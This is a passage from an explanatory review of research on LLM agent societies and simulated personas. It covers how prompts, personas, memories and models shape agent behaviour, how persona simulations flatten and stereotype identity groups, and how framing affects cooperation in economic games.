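| Shared goal | Roles that appeared in no other kind of village |
|---|---|
| A military society with advanced technology, strong defences and basic survival needs | Scout, strategist |
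| An artistic village with thriving culture, architecture and art | Curator, collector |

This is the closest Project Sid comes to an ablation of lore. It shows that one sentence about a village's purpose can change which jobs appear there. Repetition probably contributed to this effect. At one prompt every five to ten seconds, each agent would have received the sentence 120 to 240 times in twenty minutes, always with a request to find a goal that fitted it.

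Altera varied the village goal but never ran a village without one. With no shared goal, the thirty agents might still have become guards and farmers, or they might have just wandered about. The roles may also differ more in name than in substance. If an agent in a military village explores unknown territory, its stated goal will probably mention enemies, and GPT-4o will label it a scout. In an artistic village, an agent taking the same walk would say it was looking for museum pieces and be labelled a collector. Comparing how far the two agents walked and what they brought back would show whether the village goal changed their behaviour or mainly how they described it. The paper breaks actions down by role, but not by type of village.

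### How the priests became a discovery

Altera's technical report, *Project Sid*, openly describes Pastafarianism as a "fixed doctrine" introduced by a designated group of agents so that the researchers could track the spread of one religion over time. This is a reasonable experiment, just as epidemiologists can study how a disease spreads without seeing it arise spontaneously. The researchers also acknowledge that their agents cannot show institutions such as democracy or money arising from nothing, because they run on models trained on human knowledge. They add that the agents lack strong drives such as curiosity or a will to survive.

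The company's earlier publicity was less careful. In the launch video of September 2024, Yang presented Project Sid as the first agent civilisation, and much of the press accepted this claim without question. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* said the agents had been "left to their own devices" and described crooked priests who bribed the townsfolk, but didn't mention that the priests had been assigned their role. CryptoSlate's headline said the civilisation "develops priest-led cults". The bribery story comes from the video, in which a priest became the busiest trader by paying people to convert. The technical report doesn't analyse that episode, so there is no way to tell how much of it the priest's persona had suggested.

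Coverage partly improved once the configurations were public. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* reported that the characters "suddenly found religion", but two sentences later said a small group of priests had seeded it. It also said the personalities evolved on their own after a couple of text prompts, although all 500 agents had written personas. Tom's Hardware correctly wrote that the testers had got some agents to spread the faith.

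Yang told Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin who was interviewing him, that there is no agreed measure of whether a society of agents spreads culture well, or of how many religions it should have. Mitchell replied that showing such things can emerge was a benchmark in itself. That is fair for the division of labour, which the agents worked out among themselves, but not for a church with twenty appointed missionaries. Mitchell had described the difficulty in The Transmitter's introduction to the interview, where he noted that experimenters can prompt agents with goals and ideas and use the model's ability to role-play to encourage interesting social dynamics.

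## Ablations and persona swaps inside running societies

The Smallville researchers never reran their town without Isabella's plan, and every village in Altera's jobs experiment had some shared goal, but four studies from 2026 change the designers' text and run the simulation again. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, compares populations with different motivation text, and with or without personality traits, in a world where agents can starve. Alisch and colleagues ran one world of 50 agents ten times and also swapped personas and memories between agents. Roytburg and Ippolito gave the same Moltbook personas to different models. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues studied single agents alone on simulated islands rather than a society, but they removed the file that described some of the agents' character.

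| Study | Agents per run | Model | What changed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraLingua* | 20 at the start | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Motivation text, personality traits | 5 per condition |
| Cloos and colleagues | 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Character file and system prompt | 13 with the file, 5 without |
| Alisch and colleagues | 50 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Persona collection; single agents' personas or memories | 10 with the main collection, 5 with each of three others |
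| Roytburg and Ippolito | 20, 30 or 40 | Five open models | Which model plays which persona | 214 |

### A few lines of motivation

The agents in *TerraLingua* live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Eating restores energy, and an agent with enough of it can produce a child. Agents can also leave short texts, called artifacts, on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. A run ends when the last agent dies or after 3,000 steps.

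The standard prompt ends with a few lines stating that the agent has no set goal and can choose its own. They suggest goals such as exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting, and add that the effects of artifacts are yet to be discovered. The researchers compared this prompt with one that stopped after the rules of the world and with one that called the agent "driven by a desire to create and innovate".

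| Motivation text | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| None | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creativity | 108 | 9.62 |

The creativity text nearly doubled the number of artifacts per agent, but the populations died out about fifteen times sooner. They lasted 108 steps on average, and since no agent can live beyond 100 steps, they barely outlived their founders. The agents wrote instead of foraging and reproducing. Claude models labelled the behaviour in each agent's log and found 0.25 instances of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction per agent. With so few births, 9.62 artifacts per agent comes to only about 200 in an entire run.

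The extra writing is unsurprising because the prompt instructed agents to look for new ways to combine artifacts. The extinction is more surprising, because nothing in the prompt called for an early death. The prompt encouraged agents to take risks, but it also instructed them to balance survival with creative expression.

Removing the motivation text left survival almost unchanged and cut output per agent by more than half. Five runs are too few to show whether the 5 per cent gap in survival is real. The fall in output is much larger, though part of it may come from losing the mention of artifacts rather than from a lack of purpose. Agents still built on one another's texts. The researchers used a language model to trace which artifacts drew on earlier ones, and the longest chain in each run averaged 152 links without the motivation text and 175 with it. The paper's discussion calls the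 chains without motivation shallow, but that description better fits the condition where agents could write artifacts but not read them, in which the longest chain averaged 51 links.

The reduced prompt still described the agent as "an autonomous living being" that shares a world with others, warned it of death, and listed creating an artifact among its actions.

Changes to the scaffold also had large effects. Populations lasted 755 steps when agents saw their last 20 steps instead of one, and 2,251 steps when agents could not see existing artifacts. The researchers suspect that both results reflect the amount of text each agent had to handle.

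### Traits that supplied the vocabulary

Each persona in *TerraLingua* is a set of numerical scores for eight traits, including openness, neuroticism and dominance, rather than a biography. The prompt describes these traits as "determining the way you act". The first agents get random scores, and children inherit their parent's scores with small changes. The researchers included honesty and dominance partly to offset the cooperative habits that models acquire in training.

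Artifacts scored 0.68 for complexity both with and without the traits. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score combines the rarity of the words, the size of the text after compression, its improbability according to an older language model, and the depth of its grammar. Texts with very different messages could easily score the same.

Removing traits did change the links between artifacts. The few hubs that had drawn on many predecessors and inspired many successors became rare, and the links spread more evenly. Three other conditions showed the same pattern, and their populations all died out fairly early. Populations without traits probably did too, since the paper doesn't count them among the long-lived ones. If so, hubs may have been rare because these populations had a shorter history, rather than because they lacked personality traits.

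The traits had a more obvious influence on what agents wrote about. In several runs, agents wrote guides that gave each personality type a job. One recommended that "high openness beings" venture into unknown areas and that neurotic ones look after safety. *TerraLingua* presents this as division of labour. The agents did turn private descriptions into a public plan, but the designers supplied the categories. Without the trait list in their prompts, agents would be unlikely to sort each other by the terms of academic personality psychology. Replacing the trait names with invented words would show whether agents assign jobs by any label they receive.

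Some of the political artifacts also seem to borrow from the prompt. Late in one run, a notice appeared ordering all beings to report to a command hub, followed by manifestos calling on them to "seek their own goals and collaborate freely". The standard prompt includes the phrase "free to choose your own goals", and dominance is one of the agents' traits. If that run used the standard prompt, the designers had supplied the ideas behind both positions, but not the exchange of orders, refusals and new threats that lasted nearly 200 steps.

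### Alone on an island

Cloos and colleagues removed the text about character from agents that had no contact with anyone. Each agent was a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, that controlled a body through text commands. Its island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island and the conversation reset every hour, and only the agent's files persisted. Over 30 hours, thirteen agents stacked towers, laid out pictures, bowled with the rock and tested how throws work.

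The paper calls the instructions minimal because they named no task or activity. But they included SOUL.md, a file that described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The instructions therefore encouraged exploration, although they didn't mention bowling.

Five more agents ran without SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt, and the researchers compared how many kinds of activity each group took up over time. They changed both texts together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A great deal also stayed in place:

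- The island still had two high points, the Peak and the Spire, and plenty of loose objects.
- The agents could still jump, pick things up, place them and throw them.
- A program still prompted the assistant to continue whenever it stopped.

An agent in that position is likely to climb and stack things whether or not a file describes it as curious. Similar counts in the two groups would mean the remaining text and objects were enough to produce variety, but the file could still have an effect in a world with less text and fewer objects.

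With only five agents, the comparison could also miss large differences. A comparison of 5 agents with 13 will reliably detect a gap only if it is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation between agents. Differences in a single activity are even harder to detect. If none of the five went bowling, as many as 45 per cent of such agents might still bowl. Even agents with identical text varied a good deal. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, while one spent most of its time laying patterns and never set foot on a raised platform. The researchers also counted activities from a fixed list, which they had drawn up by watching recorded runs, so a new kind of activity could not raise the count.

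### Exchanging personas and memories

In the world Alisch and colleagues built, agents talk through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each has a fixed persona and a memory that it writes itself. The researchers saved complete copies of the agents at set times, so they could give a copy another agent's persona or memory and test it without disturbing the running world. For Agnes, the village baker, this could mean keeping her biography and replacing her memories with those of Piet the carter.

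For the main test, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and paired it with twenty ordinary agents. Each copy completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of behaviour. They combined these measures into a distance from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
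| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

In the researchers' summary, swapping personas and swapping memories each moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way to its donor. Memories had a slightly larger effect overall, and the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. Authoritarian memories still affected an agent with an ordinary persona, and an authoritarian persona still affected an agent with ordinary memories.

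However, the memory result doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memories. It chose what to record and how to word it, so the transplant also carried over part of its persona. A cleaner test would have a neutral writer turn the agent's notes into a plain record of events before the transplant. All twenty pairs also shared the same donor, which was about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary agents. A milder persona might leave weaker traces in memory.

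The researchers then restarted the world with some agents' memories swapped, this time along with their conversation histories. Two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, kept their personas but swapped everything they had written and said. In the next 24 hours, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 directed messages, 37 per cent of them to Leonard's former partners. In a restart without the swap, Jacquelynn sent 53. Mary, previously Leonard's regular contact, stopped writing to him and began writing to Jacquelynn.

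Swapping only the personas of the same two agents changed how active they were about as much as the exchanges of memory and history did. But it barely affected whether they preferred public posts or private messages, which followed the history almost completely. These averages are tentative because they come from six exchanges in one world.

The island agents show more simply that written memories influence behaviour. When Cloos and colleagues deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse at the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief improved the agent's performance.

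Swapping a persona late in a run will therefore probably understate how much the designers' text contributed. Rewriting a persona before the first step changes the prompt and every memory the agent goes on to write, while rewriting it after 65 hours changes only the prompt and leaves the old persona's notes in place.

### Lasting pairs and persona collections

As the ten worlds went on, most agents stopped talking to most others. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact in seven consecutive hours, and about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs qualified in each world. Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four of the worlds, while chance would produce about 12, given how many lasting partners each agent had. All ten worlds began with the same personas and empty memories, so the extra recurring pairs must come from something fixed in the set-up. The personas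 are the obvious candidate, though the agents' schedules were fixed too.

Differences between agents' personality questionnaire results did not predict which pairs lasted, and similarity between their persona texts predicted it only weakly. To compare predictors, the researchers trained a statistical model on nine worlds and tested it on the tenth. They scored it by how often it ranked a pair that lasted above one that faded, so guessing would score 0.5. Persona similarity scored 0.55, and the emotions and traits that the two agents expressed at first contact scored 0.65. The paper emphasizes this first-contact tone most, but how much the agents talked was a better predictor, at 0.75, and adding tone to that model barely improved it.

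Personas can affect which agents form lasting pairs even if similarity doesn't. For example, a retired teacher who loves giving advice and a student who keeps asking for it might pair up in every world, despite having little in common. The model also matters. When the researchers ran the same personas ten times on Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more worlds.

Replacing the whole collection of personas had a clearer effect.

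| Persona collection | Model | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (the main collection) | Qwen3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| PersonaHub | Qwen3.5 | 5 | About 5 |
| Anthology | Qwen3.5 | 5 | About 5 |
| Twin-2K-500 | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 13 |
| Nemotron | Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron | GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 |
| Nemotron | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 |

The Twin-2K-500 personas come from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions, and agents that used them had four times as many lasting partners as those in the main collection. The collections differ in several ways, so the table can't show which feature of the text is responsible. When the researchers removed the survey-derived sections step by step, the agents' personality results moved closer to those of the other collections. Limiting the main collection's agents to the public feed changed the network about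 as much as switching to Twin-2K-500, without any change to the personas.

Changing the model had the largest effect. The figures for GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from one world each, but an increase from 3 partners to 23 or 39, out of a possible 49, is hard to attribute to chance.

### Crossing personas with models

Roytburg and Ippolito rotated personas among models by dividing the personas in a run into equal groups, assigning one model to each group, and changing the assignments in later runs. Two models shared the network in 100 runs, three in 90 and four in 24. The same personas received an average of 11.5 comments per post when they ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when they ran on Magistral-Small.

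Persona's share of the variation in comments fell from 8.6 to 5.6 per cent as more models joined. Even these figures are probably too high, because they measure how well persona fits the data used to estimate its effect. On data held back from the estimate, persona explained 7 per cent of the variation with two models, 3 per cent with three and minus 7 per cent with four. A negative figure means that guessing the average for every agent would have been more accurate. The model explained 7, 15 and 32 per cent on the same held-back data.

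The amount a factor explains depends on how much it varies, so this result doesn't show that personas are weak in general. The personas all came from one platform for AI agents, and the paper's examples include an analyst of the agent economy and a security auditor. Persona would explain more in a more varied cast, such as one with a priest, a thief and a young child.

The scaffold also influenced how much each model's agents posted and how many comments they received. The researchers temporarily barred a model's agents from posting when they had written too large a share of the posts. Without this rule, GLM-4 agents wrote 74 to 83 per cent of all posts. In a network of three models, removing the rule took gpt-oss-20b agents from receiving 27 per cent more comments than expected under random mixing to 52 per cent fewer.

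Every system prompt placed its agent on Moltbook, "a social platform for AI agents and their humans". The control experiments varied the posting rule, the share of agents that act at each step and the randomness of the feed, but kept this sentence. The results may therefore not carry over to agents told they are villagers.

### Why the effects differ in size

A few lines about creativity caused whole populations to die out, while personas barely predicted which agents were popular. These findings are compatible because one concerns survival and the other popularity.

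A small change in behaviour can have a large effect when agents have to survive. A population in *TerraLingua* lasts only if births keep up with deaths, so a prompt that makes every agent eat and reproduce a little less can cause it to die out. Agents on a simulated social network can't starve, so the same prompt there would probably just lead to more posts.

The range of activities seems to depend less on the character text, although the evidence is thin. Communication, exploration and planning were common in every *TerraLingua* condition, while specialisation, record keeping and creativity varied much more. The first three follow closely from the rules and available actions, so agents may need little encouragement to take them up.

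Individual style follows persona more closely, but not in every respect. In Alisch and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent's initial personality results predicted its average level on 199 of the 241 traits measured in its messages, but on only 2 of 11 emotions. Roytburg and Ippolito tried to identify both model and persona from the text and found that the model affects wording more than the persona does.

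A new persona collection can make every agent more sociable, and the network more connected, without changing which agents attract the most attention. Roytburg and Ippolito compared agents within the same network, so their figures for persona and model only capture differences between agents. The sentence about a platform for AI agents appears in every prompt, so it would explain none of that variation even if it doubled the number of comments every agent received.

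## Personas that turn into stereotypes

Designers who simulate a town with hundreds of agents rarely write a life story for each one. Many agents get a few lines, and some get little more than a job or a demographic label. The model fills in the rest with whatever its training text associates with those words. If Agnes's prompt said only "village baker", she would probably still rise before dawn and know everyone's business, as bakers in stories do, and so would every other baker in the simulation.

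A stereotyped persona is a caricature that exaggerates a group's distinctive traits and loses the variety within the group. Even a name can trigger this stereotyping. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "engineer" as the occupation for 95.2 per cent of prompts with male names. For female names, it mostly answered teacher, engineer or executive. Llama 3.1 70B gave "monk" as the occupation for one in five people with Asian names.

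### How to measure a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the first formal measure. It describes any simulation by four dimensions, which give the method its name.

| Dimension | What it covers | For Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Where and when the scene takes place, and how the prompt words it | A chat in her shop |
| Model | Which language model produces the text | GPT-4 |
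| Persona | Who is speaking or acting | A village baker |
| Topic | What the scene is about | Rebuilding the mill |

Lore and frame both count as context here. The researchers then apply two tests, individuation and exaggeration.

Individuation measures whether a persona makes a detectable difference to what the model writes. GPT-4 writes 100 comments on a topic as, say, a nonbinary person and another 100 on the same topic as just "a person". The researchers convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier on 80 per cent of the comments to tell the two groups apart, then score it on the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and rules out caricature. A high score does not by itself show caricature, because people from different groups often do hold different views.

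Exaggeration is the extent to which the persona crowds out the topic. One of the topics was how to dress for a funeral, and for a nonbinary persona the measurement works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes comments as a nonbinary person with no topic, and comments about funeral dress as "a person".
2. The researchers pick out the words that are significantly more common in one set than in the other. "Gender", "identity" and "binary" define the persona, while "funeral", "dress" and "dark" define the topic.
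3. They represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. They average the words in each group and subtract the topic average from the persona average. This gives an axis, V, which points from funerals towards gender identity.
4. They take the comments that GPT-4 wrote about funeral dress as a nonbinary person and calculate how closely each one points along V. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

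The exaggeration score is (c − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic), where c is the average similarity of those comments, c_topic is the average for comments generated with only a topic, and c_persona is the average for comments generated with only a persona. If c_topic is −0.2, c_persona is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the comments lie halfway between advice on clothes and general remarks about gender.

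The researchers tested 14 personas in an online forum and in interviews. Every persona averaged above 0.95 on individuation in the interviews, so that measure revealed little about how they differed. Exaggeration separated the personas better. On the forum, GPT-4 caricatured nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people most. The five most caricatured groups in the interviews were the same, except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. On the topic of reading guitar music, the nonbinary persona wrote about music transcending gender, while the "man" persona thanked the author of a helpful guide.

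Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, with the highest scores for health, philosophy and religion, and education. Scores fell as the researchers narrowed "health" in five steps to questions such as what had helped someone's mental health most during a dark period. This matters for agent towns because "What do you do next?" is a very broad question. Smallville's prompt about John Lin seeing his son in the garden gives the model something specific to respond to, so it should be less likely to produce a stereotypical pharmacist.

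The exaggeration score misses stereotypes that stay on topic. GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low, although its comments contained many gender stereotypes and, when given no topic, it praised its new vacuum cleaner. The method also compares a model's outputs only with each other, so researchers need responses from real people to find out whether people are more varied.

### Less variety than in people

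*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers to the same open-ended questions from 3,200 people and four models from mid-2023, covering 16 identities. The models' answers were less varied than people's on every question and by almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

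The researchers also had people imitate groups they did not belong to. For several groups, including nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were more similar to these imitations than to answers from members of the group. For example, when GPT-4 was assigned the persona of a person with impaired vision, its answer to a question about immigration mentioned that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

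Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers to the World Values Survey with those of real Singaporeans, and the simulated answers varied less on every item. On benefits fraud, people's answers had a standard deviation of 2.20, while every simulated respondent gave the same answer. The gap was smallest on homosexuality, where the simulated answers had about two-thirds of the human variance.

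The most detailed evidence comes from *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). The study built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared each persona's answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona explains, as a share of the variance in people's answers | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
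| Correlation with the typical answer for that profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | n/a | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of independent dimensions across the 15 questions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Real people with the same profile disagree about many things. The models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile, so they matched individuals poorly. They also relied on a few parts of the persona, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential item, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

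Repeating a prompt restored little of the missing variety, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. Agnes may be a range of possible bakers, as Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play implies, but the range is narrow on questions like these. Two versions of her could still diverge over a long simulation.

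Other studies find the same narrowing by different methods. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested 28 models against the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey. The personas' attitudes were more tightly linked than people's, so knowing one opinion made the others easier to predict. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), each model played 1,144 personas. Their personality scores formed a few clusters near the human average, with hardly any unusual characters. The paper concludes that adding more personas does not fix this, so a town of 1,000 agents may contain little more variety than a town of 100.

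The cause is less certain than the effect. Wang and colleagues point out that training text rarely identifies its author's background, so much of what a model learns about a group may come from outsiders. This fits their imitation results well. They also suggest that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model trained only to predict text does best by matching the full range of continuations, including the rare ones. Later training towards answers that people prefer is a more plausible cause. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that such training reduces variety, but do not claim that it explains their own results.

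### The typical nurse and the typical guard

Jobs matter more than survey demographics in most agent towns, but there is less evidence about them. The largest study, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to write over 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 occupations, then compared the profiles with American labour statistics.

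The models usually assigned one gender to each job. All four exaggerated existing imbalances, so jobs held mostly by women in reality went to women even more often in the profiles. The profiles were also less racially varied than the real workforce. The share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic.

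This matters for towns whose designers let a model write the personas, as Altera did for most of its 500 agents. Ten separate requests for a nurse may well produce ten women. The researchers sent each request in a fresh conversation so that the models couldn't balance one profile against another. A designer who asks for all ten nurses at once might get a more varied group.

The study shows who gets a job, but not how they behave in it. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) comes closer to a simulation because it gives labels such as farmer, labourer, doctor and CEO to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. But it tests whether the label affects how well the agent performs. Neither study compares fifty simulated guards with fifty real ones. The survey results make it likely that the simulated guards would be more alike, but they don't show by how much.

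### When the village repeats its cast list

Suppose Harrow End, Agnes's village, has twelve guards and eight traders and votes on a night-time curfew. Suppose also that three-quarters of real guards and a quarter of real traders would support it. The second row of the table shows the result if every agent votes like the typical member of its occupation.

| Villagers | Guards for | Guards against | Traders for | Traders against | Total |
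|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as people | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 to 9 |
| All typical of their job | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 to 8 |

The curfew passes in both villages by almost the same margin. But the second village appears to have a conflict between guards and traders, and a researcher could easily report that the agents had polarised, even though their interaction may not have caused the split. The second village also lacks the three guards and two traders who disagreed with their own groups, and these are the people most likely to carry an argument from one group to the other.

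Division of labour can be misread in the same way. If a prompt calls an agent a farmer and the agent farms, it may only be following the prompt. In Project Sid's jobs experiment, the agents chose their own roles, but the model's stereotype of a fisher, for example, could still explain why most actions stayed within one role. Before crediting a town with organising its work, researchers would want to see agents depart from their labels when circumstances change, such as guards helping with the harvest when farmers are scarce.

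These results need not conflict with Roytburg and Ippolito's finding that persona explained less than a tenth of the variation in comments per post, because the two measures are quite different. An agent answers a survey question by itself, and its persona often contains a strong hint about the answer, while the number of comments it receives depends on what all the other agents do. Caricature should therefore show up mainly in what agents say and choose, and less in how popular they are.

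The no-contact comparison is easy to run here. If the villagers already split by occupation when asked about the curfew without having talked to each other, the later vote is not evidence that their conversations divided them.

### Does a longer biography help?

Giving the model more detail about each person may not reduce stereotyping if a model wrote that detail. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more of a persona a model wrote, the further the simulated votes and opinions drifted from real data. The personas also became more positive in tone. The reason may be that the model fills the biography with the same associations it would have used anyway. If so, three paragraphs about the baker Agnes's warm smile and love of her community would make her more stereotypical.

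*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports the more hopeful finding that personality scores come closer to human ones as profiles become "more detailed and realistic". The two findings are compatible if realism matters as much as detail. This study also examines the distribution of personality scores across a population, which can improve even if no persona matches a particular person.

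Smaller changes help a little. Wang and colleagues found that a name such as Darnell Pierre generally brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, was less useful because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. Short personas full of arbitrary details, such as a pet cat and a favourite meal, produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels on three of the four models. That is encouraging for designers who want a lively town, although these personas were compared with other prompts, not with people.

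### Personas from real interviews

Park, who also led the Smallville study, made the most thorough attempt to base personas on real people instead of stereotypes. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then imitates each person without being given the answer it has to predict.

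| What the prediction uses | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph by the participant | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second and third rows should worry anyone who builds agent towns, because agents given demographics did barely better than giving everybody the same answer, and agents given the short paragraph did no better than those given demographics. The paragraph covered the participant's background, personality and demographic details, much like a typical Smallville biography. Agents given both the interview and the survey closed two-thirds of the gap between giving everybody the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency.

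Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including reduced variance and attitudes that match ideology too closely. The combined material closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between demographic personas and real people, and 57 per cent for reduced variance. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised the median to 69.3 per cent, but designers can't do this for a village event that no real group has been asked about.

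*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), which also added interview material to prompts, similarly found that more information produced more varied answers, though they remained much less varied than people's in every condition.

The interviews did not make economic behaviour more realistic. In games about trust, sharing and cooperation, the simulated participants stayed closer to the rational, money-maximising choice than real people did, whichever persona they had. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a similar excess of rationality in simulated people built from extensive survey data. The simulated people did not, for example, show the attraction effect, in which a clearly worse alternative makes a similar but better option more appealing. Trading, paying taxes and sharing a harvest are more like economic games than opinion surveys, so interviews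 may give villagers more believable opinions without making them bargain like people.

The length of the transcripts is also a practical problem. They averaged 6,491 words, so 25 villagers would need about 160,000 words of biography. A scaffold would probably have to retrieve passages as they became relevant, and none of these experiments tested whether the benefit would remain under retrieval.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that no fixed persona can be detailed enough. It cites decades of research showing that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people differ from each other. It also proves, under two assumptions, that fixed personas cannot reproduce behaviour specific to a population and its circumstances. The proof may not fully apply to agents in a simulated town, because their memories change, but it is still a good reason to check how a guard behaves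 at home as well as at the gate.

Comparison with human data is the best safeguard if it covers differences within groups. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents with 120 people in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Across the experiment's conditions, the agents' behaviour correlated with people's at 0.915. That is impressive, but a correlation between averages can be high even when the agents are all alike. If people pay 4, 8 and 12 coins on average in three conditions and agents pay 5, 9 and 13, the correlation is perfect, even if every agent in a condition pays the same amount. A test for caricature in Harrow End would have to compare the share of guards who oppose the curfew with the share among real guards.

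## How stories and settings change cooperation

Economic games let researchers test background lore and framing prompts while keeping personas fixed. The rules set what each player can earn, so researchers can rewrite the story around a game without changing the payoffs. If agents then cooperate more, the new text caused the increase. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of text this way in a simulated village, because a new sentence about the harvest may also change what the villagers can gain.

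### Two games and a change of name

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each player earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns 2. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

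The public goods game creates the same conflict in a group. Four players receive 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends up with 15 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 21.25 tokens and the others with 11.25 each.

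In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma as either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". People cooperated more often in the Community Game. The name may have changed what they valued or what they expected of each other. A language model might also cooperate more because it continues whatever familiar text the prompt resembles, such as a story about helpful neighbours.

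### Friends, chief executives and diplomats

Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran an early test on language models in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combining four games with five settings: a summit between two nations, a meeting of chief executives, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between teammates who both want promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played all 20 combinations 300 times in single-round games.

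One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and cooperating alone gives the lowest. In snowdrift, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is always better. A model that follows incentives should therefore treat the games differently, while one that follows the story should treat them the same.

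The researchers estimated how much each game and setting helped predict a model's choices. The table shows totals of these estimates, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Model | Four games | Five settings | Friends' chat alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

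GPT-4 mostly followed the incentives, tending to cooperate in the two games where mutual cooperation earned 10 points and to defect in the two where a lone defector could earn 10. In the friends' chat, however, it cooperated in every game. For GPT-3.5, the settings mattered four times as much as the games, but neither predicted much because the model usually defected. Lorè and Heydari conclude that LLaMa-2 responded more to games than to settings. This is true of the average effect per game or setting, but the total effects are about equal because there were five settings and only four games.

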